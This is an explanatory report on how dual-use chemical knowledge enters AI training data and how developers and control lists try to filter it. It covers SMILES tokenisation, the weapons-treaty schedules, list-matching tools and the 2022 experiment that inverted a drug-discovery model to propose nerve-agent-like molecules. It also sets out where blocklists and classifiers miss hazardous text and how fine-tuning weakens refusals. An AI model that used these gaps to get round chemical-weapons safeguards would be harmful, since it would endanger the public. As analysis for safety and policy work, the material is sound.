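# Dual-use chemical knowledge in AI training data and how it is filtered

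## How chemistry is written down and where it enters training data

Dual-use chemistry is chemical knowledge that has legitimate uses but could also be used to cause deliberate harm. For example, a page explaining how a substance attacks the body can be useful to both a toxicologist and a poisoner. This problem predates computing, and AI developers now face it because of how large language models are trained. These programs first learn to predict text from an enormous sample, called the pretraining corpus, and they learn chemistry along with everything else in it.

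Developers can remove some dual-use chemistry text before training, alter the model afterwards, or screen users' requests. All three methods depend on recognising dangerous content, which is difficult in chemistry because one substance can appear under a dozen names and notations, and much of what is published about hazardous substances is safety advice.

### One molecule, many spellings

Ethanol, the alcohol in wine and hand gel, has the molecular formula C2H6O, which means that each molecule contains two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. Dimethyl ether, a propellant gas used in spray cans, has the same formula because it contains the same atoms in a different arrangement. A formula alone therefore does little to identify a compound, especially a large one, because a larger formula fits many more arrangements.

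Names work better, but one compound can have many. Ethanol is also called alcohol, ethyl alcohol, grain alcohol and spirit, and it has brand names and names in other languages as well. Systematic names follow the rules of IUPAC, the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, and describe the structure: "ethan" stands for a chain of two carbons, and "ol" for the oxygen–hydrogen group attached to it. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) points out that even a single molecule can have several valid IUPAC names. When it tested models on naming structures, it accepted any name that a parsing program could turn back into the right molecule.

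The Chemical Abstracts Service, a division of the American Chemical Society, gives each substance a registry number, called the CAS number. Ethanol's is 64-17-5. The last digit guards against typing errors, and no part of the number encodes structure, so nobody can tell from it what the molecule looks like or whether it resembles another.

Two other notations suit computers better. SMILES writes a molecule as a short line of text by following its bonds from atom to atom, leaving out most hydrogens. Ethanol can be written as `CCO`, as `OCC` if the writer starts at the oxygen, or as `C(O)C` if the writer starts at the middle atom, with parentheses around the side branch. InChI is a longer identifier that software computes from the structure. For ethanol, its layers give the formula, then the connections between numbered atoms, then the hydrogens on each atom.

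| Form | Ethanol | Dimethyl ether |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | C2H6O | C2H6O |
| Common name | alcohol, ethyl alcohol | methyl ether, DME |
| Systematic name | ethanol | methoxymethane |
| CAS number | 64-17-5 | 115-10-6 |
| SMILES | `CCO`, `OCC`, `C(O)C` | `COC` |
| InChI | `InChI=1S/C2H6O/c1-2-3/h3H,2H2,1H3` | `InChI=1S/C2H6O/c1-3-2/h1-2H3` |

A plain text search for a molecule's SMILES can miss the molecule and also return different ones. A search for `CCO`, which is ethanol, misses ethanol written as `OCC`. It also matches ethyl acetate, a nail-varnish solvent whose SMILES, `CCOC(C)=O`, begins with the same three characters.

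One molecule can have many valid SMILES, and the usual remedy is to convert them all to a single canonical form. The program reads the string into a graph of atoms and bonds, ranks the atoms by rules that ignore their order in the string, and writes a new string from that ranking. RDKit, a free chemistry toolkit, turns all three spellings of ethanol into `CCO`. Different toolkits produce different canonical SMILES, so Heidenreich (2026), in *Where to cut, how deep*, fixed the exact RDKit version before comparing sets of molecules. InChI largely avoids this problem because everyone computes it with the same reference algorithm.

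To find a given molecule in a corpus, a developer has to locate the SMILES strings in the text, parse them, and convert them to a standard form with the same software that prepared the reference list. This method misses pages that identify the molecule only by a trade name.

### How a tokeniser cuts the string

A language model receives text as a sequence of numbers. A tokeniser splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, called tokens, and passes on a number for each. The common way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters, finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text, joins them into a new piece, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. If `CC` and `OC` are both in the vocabulary, the tokeniser might split `CCO` into `CC` and `O`, but `OCC` into `OC` and `C`. These two spellings of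 the same molecule then share no numbers, so the model has to learn from examples that they mean the same thing.

Most tokenisers take their vocabulary from ordinary prose and code. *The Tokenization Bottleneck* (Kalamkar, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) shows how this affects toluene, a common solvent with the SMILES `Cc1ccccc1`. The tokeniser of Llama 3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter), splits this string into `Cc`, `1`, `cc`, `ccc` and `1`. This spreads the ring of six carbons, which a chemist sees as one unit, over all five tokens. The median SMILES string in the paper's data took 41 tokens. Adding 17,795 tokens to the vocabulary, most of them frequent fragments of molecules, reduced the median to 10.

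The change affected what the model could learn. Kalamkar and colleagues trained two copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 further on the same chemistry text, one with the old vocabulary and one with the new, then asked all three versions to write the SMILES for systematic names. Out of 2,993 names, the original model got 1 exactly right, the copy with the old vocabulary got 139, and the copy with the new vocabulary got 1,695. Both copies, however, predicted water solubility worse than the original. The naming result matters for filtering because a corpus may contain the link between a name and a structure without the model learning to use it.

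Tokenisers can also damage the chemistry. *Chem42* (2025) sorts tokenisation methods into splitting by character, by atom, and by recurring fragment. Splitting by character turns `Br` (bromine) into `B` (boron) and a stray `r`. The same letters can also mean different things depending on context. `Sc` is a sulfur atom next to a carbon, whereas `[Sc]` is the metal scandium. *Tokenization for Molecular Foundation Models* (2024) counts more than half a million occurrences of this ambiguity in PubChem, the large public database of chemical substances.

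Heidenreich compared byte-pair encoding with its main rival, Unigram-LM, which starts from a large vocabulary and prunes it. In all 22 matched comparisons, the two methods built almost entirely different sets of fragments, and Unigram-LM used 29 to 41% more tokens on molecules held back for testing. Heidenreich trained no language models, so the comparison doesn't show which method works better for chemistry. But it suggests that a search for dangerous molecules should run on the text before tokenisation, because the tokens for one molecule will differ from developer to developer.

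General-purpose models used to read these strings badly. According to *Improving Chemical Understanding of LLMs via SMILES Parsing* (2025), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 60% or lower on every parsing task except a yes-or-no one. Runcie and colleagues then found that OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through a problem before answering, correctly counted the bonds between two atoms in 89% of cases when the SMILES was canonical, but did much worse on randomised spellings. By 2026, models could mostly handle the basics. In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) gave 13 models 800 questions about molecules in SMILES, and the leading ones generally did well. But the same models' refusals still shifted when a molecule was given as a name, a CAS number or an InChI.

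### Where the chemistry comes from

Most pretraining text comes from the open web, usually through Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion pages. Chemistry appears there in encyclopedia articles, lecture notes, suppliers' catalogues, forum threads and news reports, but for a long time it was hard to extract. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Essential AI, 2025) labels 23.6 billion documents from the crawl, 24 trillion tokens in all, by subject, page type, difficulty and quality. The paper gives the example of building a chemistry corpus, which once required training a dedicated classifier, a model that scores each text. With the labels, a researcher can instead write a query in under 15 minutes. A developer could also use the labels to exclude chemistry.

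The crawl's topic labels are less reliable the finer they get. A small model assigned them, having learned the task from a larger one. Essential AI measured the larger model's agreement with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The small model's overall agreement was within 3% of the larger model's. On randomly chosen documents, the larger model scored 0.88 for broad areas such as science, 0.81 for fields such as mathematics, and 0.64 one level further down, where the categories are still broader than hazardous chemistry.

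Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much of the web is chemistry, though Essential AI puts mathematics at under 0.5% of Common Crawl. Frontier developers do not seem to publish a chemistry figure for their own corpora either, and *Essential-Web v1.0* notes that even open-weight models rarely come with the composition of their data. *Data Darwinism Part I* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence. To train a model that had never seen science, the team used subject labels to remove scientific pages from a large web collection, which shrank from 4.4 to about 4.28 trillion tokens, including processing losses. This suggests that pages labelled as science made up less than 3% of the text, and chemistry only part of that. The estimate is rough and depends on the labels.

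For scientific literature there are real measurements, and they vary with what one counts:

- Qin and colleagues built a science collection of 906.5 billion tokens. Chemistry makes up 6.55% of the tokens from papers and 2.84% of those from books, which works out at about 50 billion tokens, or 5.5% of the whole.
- *UniFAR* (2026), a system for searching papers, gives chemistry 4.56% of the subject labels in its collection, against 34.19% for medicine.
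- *ChEmbed* (2025) drew on 6.2 million openly licensed papers and found about 118,000 with a chemistry tag, just under 2%. It added some 30,000 manuscripts from ChemRxiv, the field's preprint server.

The shares in *UniFAR* and *ChEmbed* describe the literature more than any model's training data, because neither paper aimed to train a general language model. A share of tokens is also a poor guide to what a model learns. In experiments by Qin and colleagues, training on raw scientific papers brought almost no improvement. Performance improved after other language models had cleaned the text and then rewritten it to spell out the steps that experts leave unsaid. Of the 655 billion tokens from papers, 440 billion are text rewritten this way. This gives developers worried about hazardous content a reason to filter after the rewriting as well as before it.

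Patents are the other big source of practical chemistry, and they can supply more text than papers. Kalamkar and colleagues gathered 5 billion tokens of chemistry patents and less than 1 billion of chemistry papers, and inserted each substance's SMILES where the patent mentions it. Entries in the PubChem database list a compound's formula, names, registry number, SMILES and InChI together, which is presumably part of how models learn to translate between them. Heidenreich's cleaned copy of PubChem held about 50 million molecules.

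Some datasets are built only to teach models chemistry. *ChemPile* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of the same name with 255 gigabytes of data and 76.7 billion tokens of text, the largest open one its creators knew of at the time.

| Part of ChemPile | What it holds | Text tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Education | textbooks, lectures, olympiad problems | 130 million |
| Paper | articles, preprints, safety data sheets | 14.1 billion |
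| LIFT | tables of properties, turned into sentences | 29.4 billion |
| mLIFT | similar material, with images of molecules | 15.0 billion |
| Code | chemistry-related software | 18.0 billion |
| Reasoning | worked problems, forum questions and answers | 20 million |
| Caption | chemical images with descriptions | 10.3 million |

More than half of the text came from tables. Chemists wrote 1,636 sentence templates, and software filled them in from datasets, turning a row of numbers into a sentence about, for example, the energy levels of methane (`C` in SMILES). Software also generated the SMILES, InChI and systematic name of each molecule, so the same compound appears in several notations, and a filter that searched for only one would miss the others.

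The paper part began with 27 million abstracts and 5 million full articles from Europe PMC, a life-sciences archive, and a classifier then picked out the chemistry. It also includes safety data sheets, which warehouses and laboratories use to learn how a product can hurt people and what to do about it. These sheets are a clear example of the dual-use problem because they are full of toxicity data but exist to keep people from harm.

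### Which chemistry causes concern

Governments and AI developers usually group the gravest misuse under CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). Within chemistry, five classes of substance recur. Chemical warfare agents are substances that states developed or used to kill or disable people, and an international convention lists many of them. Toxic industrial chemicals have large civilian uses but can injure many people if released. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water, and armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. Poisons threaten individuals, and quite a few are medicines at lower doses. Explosives are used in mining and demolition. Some illicit drugs are also given in hospitals for pain and anaesthesia.

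The boundaries depend on who draws them. Wang and colleagues assembled 282 test molecules in six groups: warfare agents, explosives, poisons, drugs controlled under US law, substances banned in sport, and harmless compounds for comparison. For each controlled molecule, they noted which authority lists it. Their scheme has a class for doping substances but no separate one for toxic industrial chemicals, whose danger depends more on quantity and handling than on the molecule. A filter that looks only for molecules is therefore of little use for these chemicals.

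The kind of information a text gives about a substance matters at least as much as the substance's class. The least sensitive texts only name the substance. Newspapers, histories and treaties often name warfare agents, and a model could not usefully discuss these agents without knowing their names. More sensitive texts describe a substance's properties, including its toxicity and behavior, the symptoms it causes and the treatments that help. Emergency doctors need this information, which could also help someone choose a substance but does not tell them how to make it. The most sensitive texts give a working procedure, meaning instructions that succeed when followed, including practical details that textbooks omit and remedies for steps that go wrong.

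Risk rises from names to properties to procedures because each stage removes more of the obstacles to causing harm. A procedure replaces the training, time and failed attempts that would stop most people without expertise. Fewer people also have a legitimate need for the information at each stage. Nearly everyone may come across the name of a warfare agent, many professions need to know its properties, and very few people have legitimate work that requires making it. Removing procedures should therefore reduce risk the most while affecting the fewest legitimate readers, if a filter can tell procedures apart from the other material.

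The way chemists build corpora for harmless purposes shows that procedure is a separate kind of knowledge. *Autonomous Chemical Mechanistic Discovery through Agentic Reasoning and Validation* (2026) describes a computational chemistry collection that includes 105 textbooks and the manual of a widely used program. Expert forum discussions about troubleshooting were added because the formal material did not cover what real work requires. Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026) make a related distinction in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*. They rank plausible text as the weakest evidence, good scores on known reactions as somewhat stronger, and experiments planned in advance, carried out and independently repeated as the strongest.

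Models have often produced text that reads plausibly but is chemically wrong. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (Malikussaid and Nuha, 2025) reports a preliminary test of Ministral-8B, a small general model, on 100 chemical tasks, with invalid SMILES in 38.7% of cases and implausible reactions in 68.4%. In 2026, Wang and colleagues asked much stronger models whether ordinary reactions from the researchers' own laboratory had worked. The models did worse than a simple statistical baseline, except for one model on one type of reaction.

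It would be a mistake to rely on this too heavily, because the tests covered everyday chemistry, the models keep improving, and a trained chemist can repair a flawed draft that a beginner could not. Even better filters would not remove a further difficulty, which is that most of the technique in any procedure is ordinary laboratory practice, spread across the textbooks and patents that make a model useful to chemists. A developer can delete the document that combines these techniques and still leave the individual techniques in the training data.

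### Where a developer can act, and how to count the mistakes

Before training, developers can filter the pretraining data to remove selected text, using either a blocklist, which flags any text containing a listed term, or a classifier. During training, they can teach the model to refuse certain requests, but this leaves the underlying knowledge in place. After training, they can use unlearning to try to change the weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, so that the model no longer shows certain knowledge. When the model is in use, separate classifiers can check requests and answers. Developers can also restrict access, as OpenAI does with GPT-Rosalind, which has looser safeguards and is one of the models that Wang and colleagues tested.

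These points differ in whom they affect. Removing text from the corpus affects every user, including toxicologists, whereas a runtime check can make an exception for a known hospital. They differ even more in how long they last. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model without runtime checks or permission, and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, can weaken its refusals. For an open-weight model, most of the protection therefore comes from the corpus and the weights.

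Any method of separating harmful material from harmless material will make mistakes, wherever it is applied. Suppose 20 documents in a collection of 1,000 are hazardous. A filter flags 50 documents, of which 16 are hazardous.

- Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged documents that really are hazardous: 16 of 50, or 32%.
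- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that the filter flags by mistake: 34 of 980, or about 3.5%.

Two thirds of what this filter removes is harmless, even though its false-positive rate is only 3.5%. That share grows as hazardous documents become rarer. If only 2 of the 1,000 documents were hazardous, and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, precision would drop to about 4%. The same arithmetic applies to requests sent to a deployed model, where a false positive means turning away a legitimate user, usually called over-refusal.

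Published filters do not always come with all three numbers. Mirza and colleagues report an F1-score of about 0.77 for the classifier that selected ChemPile's papers, based on 150 entries they labelled by hand. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it doesn't show which of the two is weak. The classifier also only had to tell chemistry from other subjects.

Lowering the score at which a classifier flags a text usually means that it misses fewer relevant texts but wrongly flags more of the others. *Essential-Web v1.0* gives an example from mathematics. At a threshold of 0.5, a simple classifier found 74.6% of the pages on trusted mathematics sites and flagged 3.8% of the crawl. At 0.1, it found 98.5% of those pages but flagged 47.9% of the crawl, so a filter that deleted every flagged page would remove almost half the corpus.

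## Matching molecules against chemical weapons control lists

Long before language models existed, governments wrote lists to separate a few dangerous chemicals from a very large number of harmless ones. An inspector or customs officer checks whether a substance is on the list and acts if it is. This is the oldest and simplest filter for dual-use chemistry, and a data filter built from the same lists has the same weaknesses.

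### The schedules and the export lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Almost every state has joined it, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees it. An annex to the treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules.

| Schedule | What it holds | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
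| 1 | warfare agents and some of their closest precursors | little or none outside research, medicine and protection |
| 2 | other toxic chemicals and precursors | some commercial use, on a smaller scale |
| 3 | toxic chemicals and precursors that industry also needs | large-scale commercial use |

A precursor is a chemical used to make another chemical. Controls are strictest for Schedule 1 and loosest for Schedule 3. *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals in the Unambiguous Identification*, an article on laboratory testing for the OPCW, says Schedule 3 chemicals are controlled less strictly because industry produces them in large quantities.

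The treaty defines chemical weapons by a general purpose criterion, under which any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. This definition applies whether or not the chemical appears in a schedule. The schedules determine what states must declare and what inspectors verify. Costanzi Research, the website of the chemist Stefano Costanzi's group at American University, warns against reading them as an exhaustive list of agents and precursors.

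The Australia Group, an informal forum of governments founded in 1985, keeps a separate list for export controls. *Expanding the Australia Group's Chemical Weapons Precursors Control List* (Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt, 2023) describes a group of 42 member countries plus the European Union, and a list of 89 precursors, each with a name and a CAS number. Members write the common controls into national law. Canada, for example, places them in Group 7 of its Export Control List (Canada Border Services Agency, 2023).

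### One line for two million molecules

Every entry on the Australia Group's list is a single chemical. Some entries in the schedules instead describe a family of chemicals that share a fixed core but differ in the groups attached at certain positions. Chemists call such a description a Markush structure.

Esters are a harmless example. An ester has a core of one carbon atom and two oxygens, with a group of atoms attached on each side. Suppose one entry on a list covered every ester in which both groups are branched or unbranched chains of one to ten carbons, with only hydrogen attached. There are 879 such groups, even if mirror-image forms count as one, so that entry would cover 879 × 879, or 772,641, molecules. Ethyl acetate, a solvent used in nail varnish, is one of the smallest.

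The first entry of Schedule 1 works the same way. It gives the nerve agents sarin and soman as examples, and Costanzi and colleagues estimate that it covers more than two million chemicals. Nobody has reported making most of these, so they have no CAS numbers and can't be included in a list of them.

Listing chemicals one at a time leaves gaps. Costanzi and colleagues compare a Schedule 2 family of precursors with the Australia Group's list. The family has only ten basic molecules, or 84 known chemicals counting salts and versions with unusual isotopes. The Australia Group lists one of the ten, along with a salt of it. When Syria joined the convention in 2013, it declared a stock of a different member of the family, one missing from the Australia Group's list. Syria may have turned to that chemical after struggling to buy materials for another agent.

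Listing chemicals by family works only if one of the listed families includes the chemical in question. The nerve agent that attackers used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 belonged to the Novichok group, and no schedule covered it. States agreed in late 2019 to add four entries to Schedule 1, two of them large families. The Australia Group soon added 24 precursors, again listing each one individually. Some related chemicals that it left out had never appeared in the literature and therefore had no CAS numbers.

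The lists differ because OPCW inspectors know enough chemistry to interpret a family of chemicals, while most export officers do not and have little time for each shipment. A family can also be too broad. Costanzi and colleagues caution that it should cover the chemicals of concern without including low-risk ones, especially for precursors with civilian uses.

### How software tests for membership

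A program can do the chemist's part of this work. If the ester family above were on a control list, a check on ethyl acetate would go as follows:

1. The program parses the notation. For `CCOC(C)=O`, this gives six atoms joined by five bonds. If the user typed a name or CAS number, the program first has to find the structure.
2. It removes differences that the list ignores. These usually include the partner ion in a salt, isotope labels and the arrangement of the atoms in space. OPCW's scientific advisers have recommended that a version of a scheduled chemical with different isotopes or a different spatial arrangement should fall under the same schedule.
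3. It reduces the result to canonical form and looks for an identical entry among the individually listed chemicals. This is a comparison of two strings.
4. If the exact search finds nothing, it turns to the families. The program looks for the ester core inside the molecule, then checks whether each attached group is one the entry allows. Ethyl acetate has one carbon on one side and two on the other, so it matches.

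A search for the core alone would flag aspirin, which contains the same core. The last check rules aspirin out because one of its attached groups includes a ring and an acid, which the entry does not allow.

The program can do this without writing out all 772,641 esters. *Representation of Markush structures* (Csepregi, Máté and colleagues, 2011) describes software from the company ChemAxon that stores a family's variable parts as rules and searches the family without listing its members.

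Costanzi's group built the Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) with the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, using ChemAxon's desktop program. An officer enters a name, CAS number or structure and sees within seconds which lists cover the chemical. The Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023) describes a database with eight sets of controls: the schedules, the Australia Group's list, a munitions list from another export-control forum, a World Customs Organization guide, and European, British and American sanctions lists relating to Syria or Russia.

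In three rounds of tests during 2022, most of the trouble came at the first step, converting a name or number into a structure. The tool could do this quickly and match the structure "under the right circumstances", in the Stimson Center's words, but when the conversion failed, testers had to look the chemical up in PubChem or another outside database. In one example from Costanzi and colleagues, the tool could not convert an isotope-labelled chemical's name or CAS number, but it found the right entries from the SMILES and InChI. It also couldn't pick a chemical's name out of a customs form or process several queries at once.

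Two other trials used more realistic conditions. Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Compliance Cheminformatics Tool (NCCT) Moves to Field Testing* reports that a Canadian response team ran the NCCT on a laptop during a simulated chemical incident. Stimson Center's *Software Tools for Strategic Chemical Trade Control Enforcement* (2024) reports that the developers also tried it on randomly selected, anonymised customs declarations. The project does not seem to have published recall or false-positive rates for any of these trials, so they show where the tool fails but not how often.

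Costanzi has since written a free web application, Chemical Match Finder for Chemical Weapons Control Lists, with its own matching engine. American University's announcement says the application covers the schedules, the Australia Group's list and the munitions list, and matches single structures and families. The announcement gives no test results either.

At least one AI system has a built-in list check. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* describes ChemCrow, a language model connected to chemistry software. When a user asks how to make a molecule, ChemCrow automatically compares it with the schedules and the Australia Group's list, and stops if it finds a match. If the molecule is unlisted, ChemCrow calculates its similarity to each listed one and issues a warning if the highest score exceeds 0.35. The usual similarity score divides the number of structural features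 that two molecules share by the number found in either, so two molecules that share 8 of 20 features would score 0.40. Such a check can catch an unlisted relative of an agent, but it will also flag harmless molecules that share enough features with one.

### Phosgene, chlorine and the trouble with running text

Even a program that read every structure correctly would make both kinds of error, because a list records only part of what makes a chemical dangerous. Phosgene, a gas that armies used in the First World War, is in Schedule 3. Factories also produce millions of tonnes of it, mostly to make polyurethane foam and polycarbonate, the clear plastic in safety glasses. Almost any text about phosgene in a patent collection will therefore concern plastics, pesticides or medicines. A filter that deleted every mention would remove ordinary industrial chemistry and safety advice for people who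 work with the gas.

Chlorine, by contrast, is on no schedule, although armies used it in the same war and OPCW investigators have concluded that attackers used it again in Syria. Listing it would subject a huge volume of ordinary trade to treaty declarations. The convention instead covers chlorine through the general purpose criterion, under which a cylinder at a waterworks is lawful but becomes a chemical weapon if someone intends to release it on a town.

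A data filter cannot apply that criterion directly. An export officer can ask who is buying a chemical, how much they want and what for, but nobody filtering a pretraining corpus knows who will eventually ask a model about a page's contents. The previous section ranked kinds of information from names through properties to working procedures. A page's text shows which of these it contains, but control lists do not distinguish between them.

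The simplest way to apply a control list to a text corpus is to turn its names into a blocklist, but many of the names are ambiguous. "Mustard" can mean a blister agent or a condiment, and "GB" can mean sarin (its military code), Great Britain or gigabytes. CAS numbers are less ambiguous because their check digit rules out about nine in ten lookalike strings, but ordinary prose seldom includes them.

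Even a correct match is weak evidence that a page is dangerous. A filter that removes every page naming a listed chemical would remove the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention and guidelines for treating casualties. It can also miss the most sensitive material, because chemists usually name a compound once and then call it "compound 4" or "the residue". If the filter reads a document in short pieces, the piece that contains the procedure may not include a listed name.

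Matching by structure would handle synonyms and chemical families, but only if a program first found the chemical names in the text and converted them to structures correctly. This was difficult for the NCCT even with customs forms, which exist to identify goods. McAllister and Holt argue in *Strengthening Global Customs to Prevent Chemical Diversion* that declarations should be required to include CAS numbers and systematic names, because customs officers often don't have them, but nobody can impose such a rule on the web.

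Control lists work better for choosing which documents in a corpus to examine more closely than for deciding which to delete. A classifier can then check whether a page that mentions phosgene is about making foam. The written rules for some classifiers that screen deployed models also cite the schedules as a reference.

### What the OPCW has said about AI

The OPCW held a conference on AI with Morocco in October 2024, and its Director-General told the Scientific Advisory Board that AI remained a priority (OPCW, 2025). On 1 January 2025, a working group of 15 experts began a one-year study of AI, and it reported in March 2026.

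The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that AI is already changing how chemists design molecules and plan their synthesis. The report says the same tools could help the OPCW anticipate threats that the schedules do not explicitly cover, but warns that misuse could reduce the time and expertise needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. In the past, would-be weapon makers needed materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from troubleshooting and scaling up. According to the report, planning software can now lower the technical barriers to working out a synthesis route. This does not mean that software can replace a skilled chemist at the bench, though the report also predicts that automated laboratories will reduce the dependence on such skill.

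Several of the report's 16 recommendations go beyond lists of substances. One is for the OPCW to develop indicators of AI misuse that national authorities could recognise, such as unusual patterns of queries on synthesis platforms, or someone acquiring toxic chemicals "without legitimate context". These indicators concern conduct and circumstances, so they come closer to the general purpose criterion than a list can. Another is to keep track of companies that sell synthesis-planning tools, particularly those that give the public access without verification, and to make them aware of the risks.

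The OPCW has little power to enforce any of this against AI developers. The report states that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, and suggests that it contribute to certification standards and join wider discussions of AI governance. The report's 16 recommendations do not include having developers filter their training data.

The recommendation most relevant to the control lists is that the OPCW explore using AI to map chemicals closely related to known warfare agents and predict their toxicity, stability and detectability. The OPCW would also look for possible ways to make those agents from uncontrolled chemicals. The purpose is to prepare for future threats, but the finished map would be dual-use, and the OPCW would have to decide who could see it.

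## The 2022 toxic-molecule experiment and the evidence of misuse since

In 2021, a small American drug company preparing a conference talk produced something like a rough version of the map that the OPCW's advisers later proposed. The computer run took less than six hours.

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, based in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses machine learning to search for rare-disease treatments. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds a conference every two years on scientific developments that might affect the weapons treaties. The laboratory invited the company to explain how someone could misuse AI built for drug discovery. According to Chemistry World, the question puzzled the company's scientists at first, because their aim was to find medicines.

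The team's main tool was a molecule generator, a program that proposes new structures. Other models predict each molecule's effects in the body, including toxicity, and the generator favours molecules that score well on these predictions. Predicted toxicity normally lowers the score. For the talk, the team made it raise the score instead, and the system proposed about 40,000 molecules that passed the team's threshold.

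Some of the molecules were known chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX. Many others were new, and a good number of those had a higher predicted toxicity than VX. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Fabio Urbina, who ran the search, called the experience "a little surreal" because the output looked so much like the company's ordinary work.

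Deleting dangerous molecules from such a system's training data may not make it safe. The nerve agents that this system proposed were not in its training data. It had learned general patterns from other molecules, mostly drug-like ones, and those patterns were enough to lead it to the agents. A filter that checked the training set against the control lists would have found none of these agents to remove.

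Urbina and Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, published the result in March 2022 with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. Their commentary, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. King's College London (2022) presented it as a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to find drugs. According to a later set of slides by Ekins, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, the four withheld details of the method, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more. The White House, the Australia Group and the FBI were in contact with the team afterwards. Ekins now asks whether researchers should do such work at all, and recommends weighing its benefits and risks before starting.

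### From a prediction to a weapon

The team made none of the molecules and did not check whether they could be made. Every claim about the new molecules therefore rests on predicted toxicity, and Urbina conceded to Chemistry World that some of the predictions would be false positives. He still thought there was a real possibility that the set contained something more potent than VX.

Nobody has measured how many of the predictions were wrong, but many probably were. A toxicity model learns from tested molecules, and the proposed molecules were unlike most of those. Predictions usually get worse for molecules that differ from the training examples. A search for extreme scores also tends to select the model's mistakes. If a model wrongly rates one in 1,000 harmless molecules as extremely toxic, a search through 10 million harmless molecules would produce 10,000 false candidates. However, the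 system did find real warfare agents, which suggests that at least part of the search covered the right kinds of molecules.

A month after publication, *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) accepted the result but rejected the alarm. It argued that computational chemists already knew a program built to reduce toxicity could be used to increase it, and that the hard parts of making a weapon come after the molecule is designed. No model at the time could reliably predict whether a molecule was feasible or affordable to make, and drug companies regularly abandon candidates that looked excellent on a computer. Weapon designers also need a chemical they can produce, store and deliver, so they may prefer a less toxic one that meets those requirements. Finally, existing agents are already lethal enough that an attacker has little reason to want a new one. Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist at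 the University of Tennessee, made a similar point to Chemistry World and added that good chemists had long been designing new molecules without AI.

These replies work well against the headline figure. Another 40,000 molecules would add little for a government that can manufacture and deliver a chemical weapon, because it already has plenty to choose from, or for a group that can't do so. The argument that nobody needs new agents is weaker. As the previous section described, no schedule covered the agent used in Salisbury at the time of the attack, so an unfamiliar molecule can have advantages other than toxicity. Von Csefalvay accepts that an agent outside the control lists would interest an attacker, but says that toxicity models do not help anyone find one.

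His point about synthesis is also weaker now, because software for planning how to make molecules has improved since 2022. Kumar and colleagues give an example from ordinary chemistry: Chemma, a language model fine-tuned on 1.28 million questions and answers about reactions. On a standard test of working one step backwards from a product, its first choice matched the recorded answer in 72.2% of cases. Working with chemists, it also helped find suitable conditions for a previously unreported reaction within 15 experiments. But Kumar and colleagues caution that such scores may not carry over to new kinds of reaction or to the laboratory. Making a designed molecule has become easier, but it is still hard for someone without training, equipment or materials.

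### What the authors proposed and what developers did

In 2022 the authors mostly asked for changes in professional conduct. They wanted companies to agree on a code of conduct and train their employees, universities to teach more ethics, and researchers to have a hotline for reporting suspicious work. They also proposed releasing models through an API, which lets outsiders use a model without receiving a copy, and said they would restrict access to their own generator this way. By 2023 their list had grown to ten recommendations, including waiting lists for users, human oversight and regulation of software.

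Von Csefalvay opposed regulation because almost all users of these tools have benign purposes, while a well-funded adversary could build its own. Shahar Avin, a risk researcher at the University of Cambridge, was more surprised by the drug-discovery community's shock than by the result. He told Chemistry World that reversing a toxicity model should have been a natural "red team" exercise, a deliberate search for ways to misuse one's own system. He recommends asking about misuse early, as a British start-up programme he advises does in its first weeks.

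None of the ten recommendations is to remove toxic compounds from training data. No developer of a molecule generator seems to have announced doing so since, although developers of some protein models have excluded hazardous biological data. The reason is probably that a model can't learn to avoid toxic drugs without examples of toxic molecules. Public programmes collect those examples for that purpose, and one run by the US government has tested more than 13,000 compounds. Removing enough related chemistry to change the 2021 result would have damaged the company's ability to screen medicines for side effects. For molecule generators, controlling who can use the model interferes less with legitimate chemistry than filtering does, provided the developer keeps the model on its own servers.

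### Who asks chatbots about poisons

Users of a molecule generator need to know how to program and enough chemistry to judge its output. A chat model accepts questions in plain language and explains its answers, so the worry shifts from experts discovering new molecules to beginners learning about known ones.

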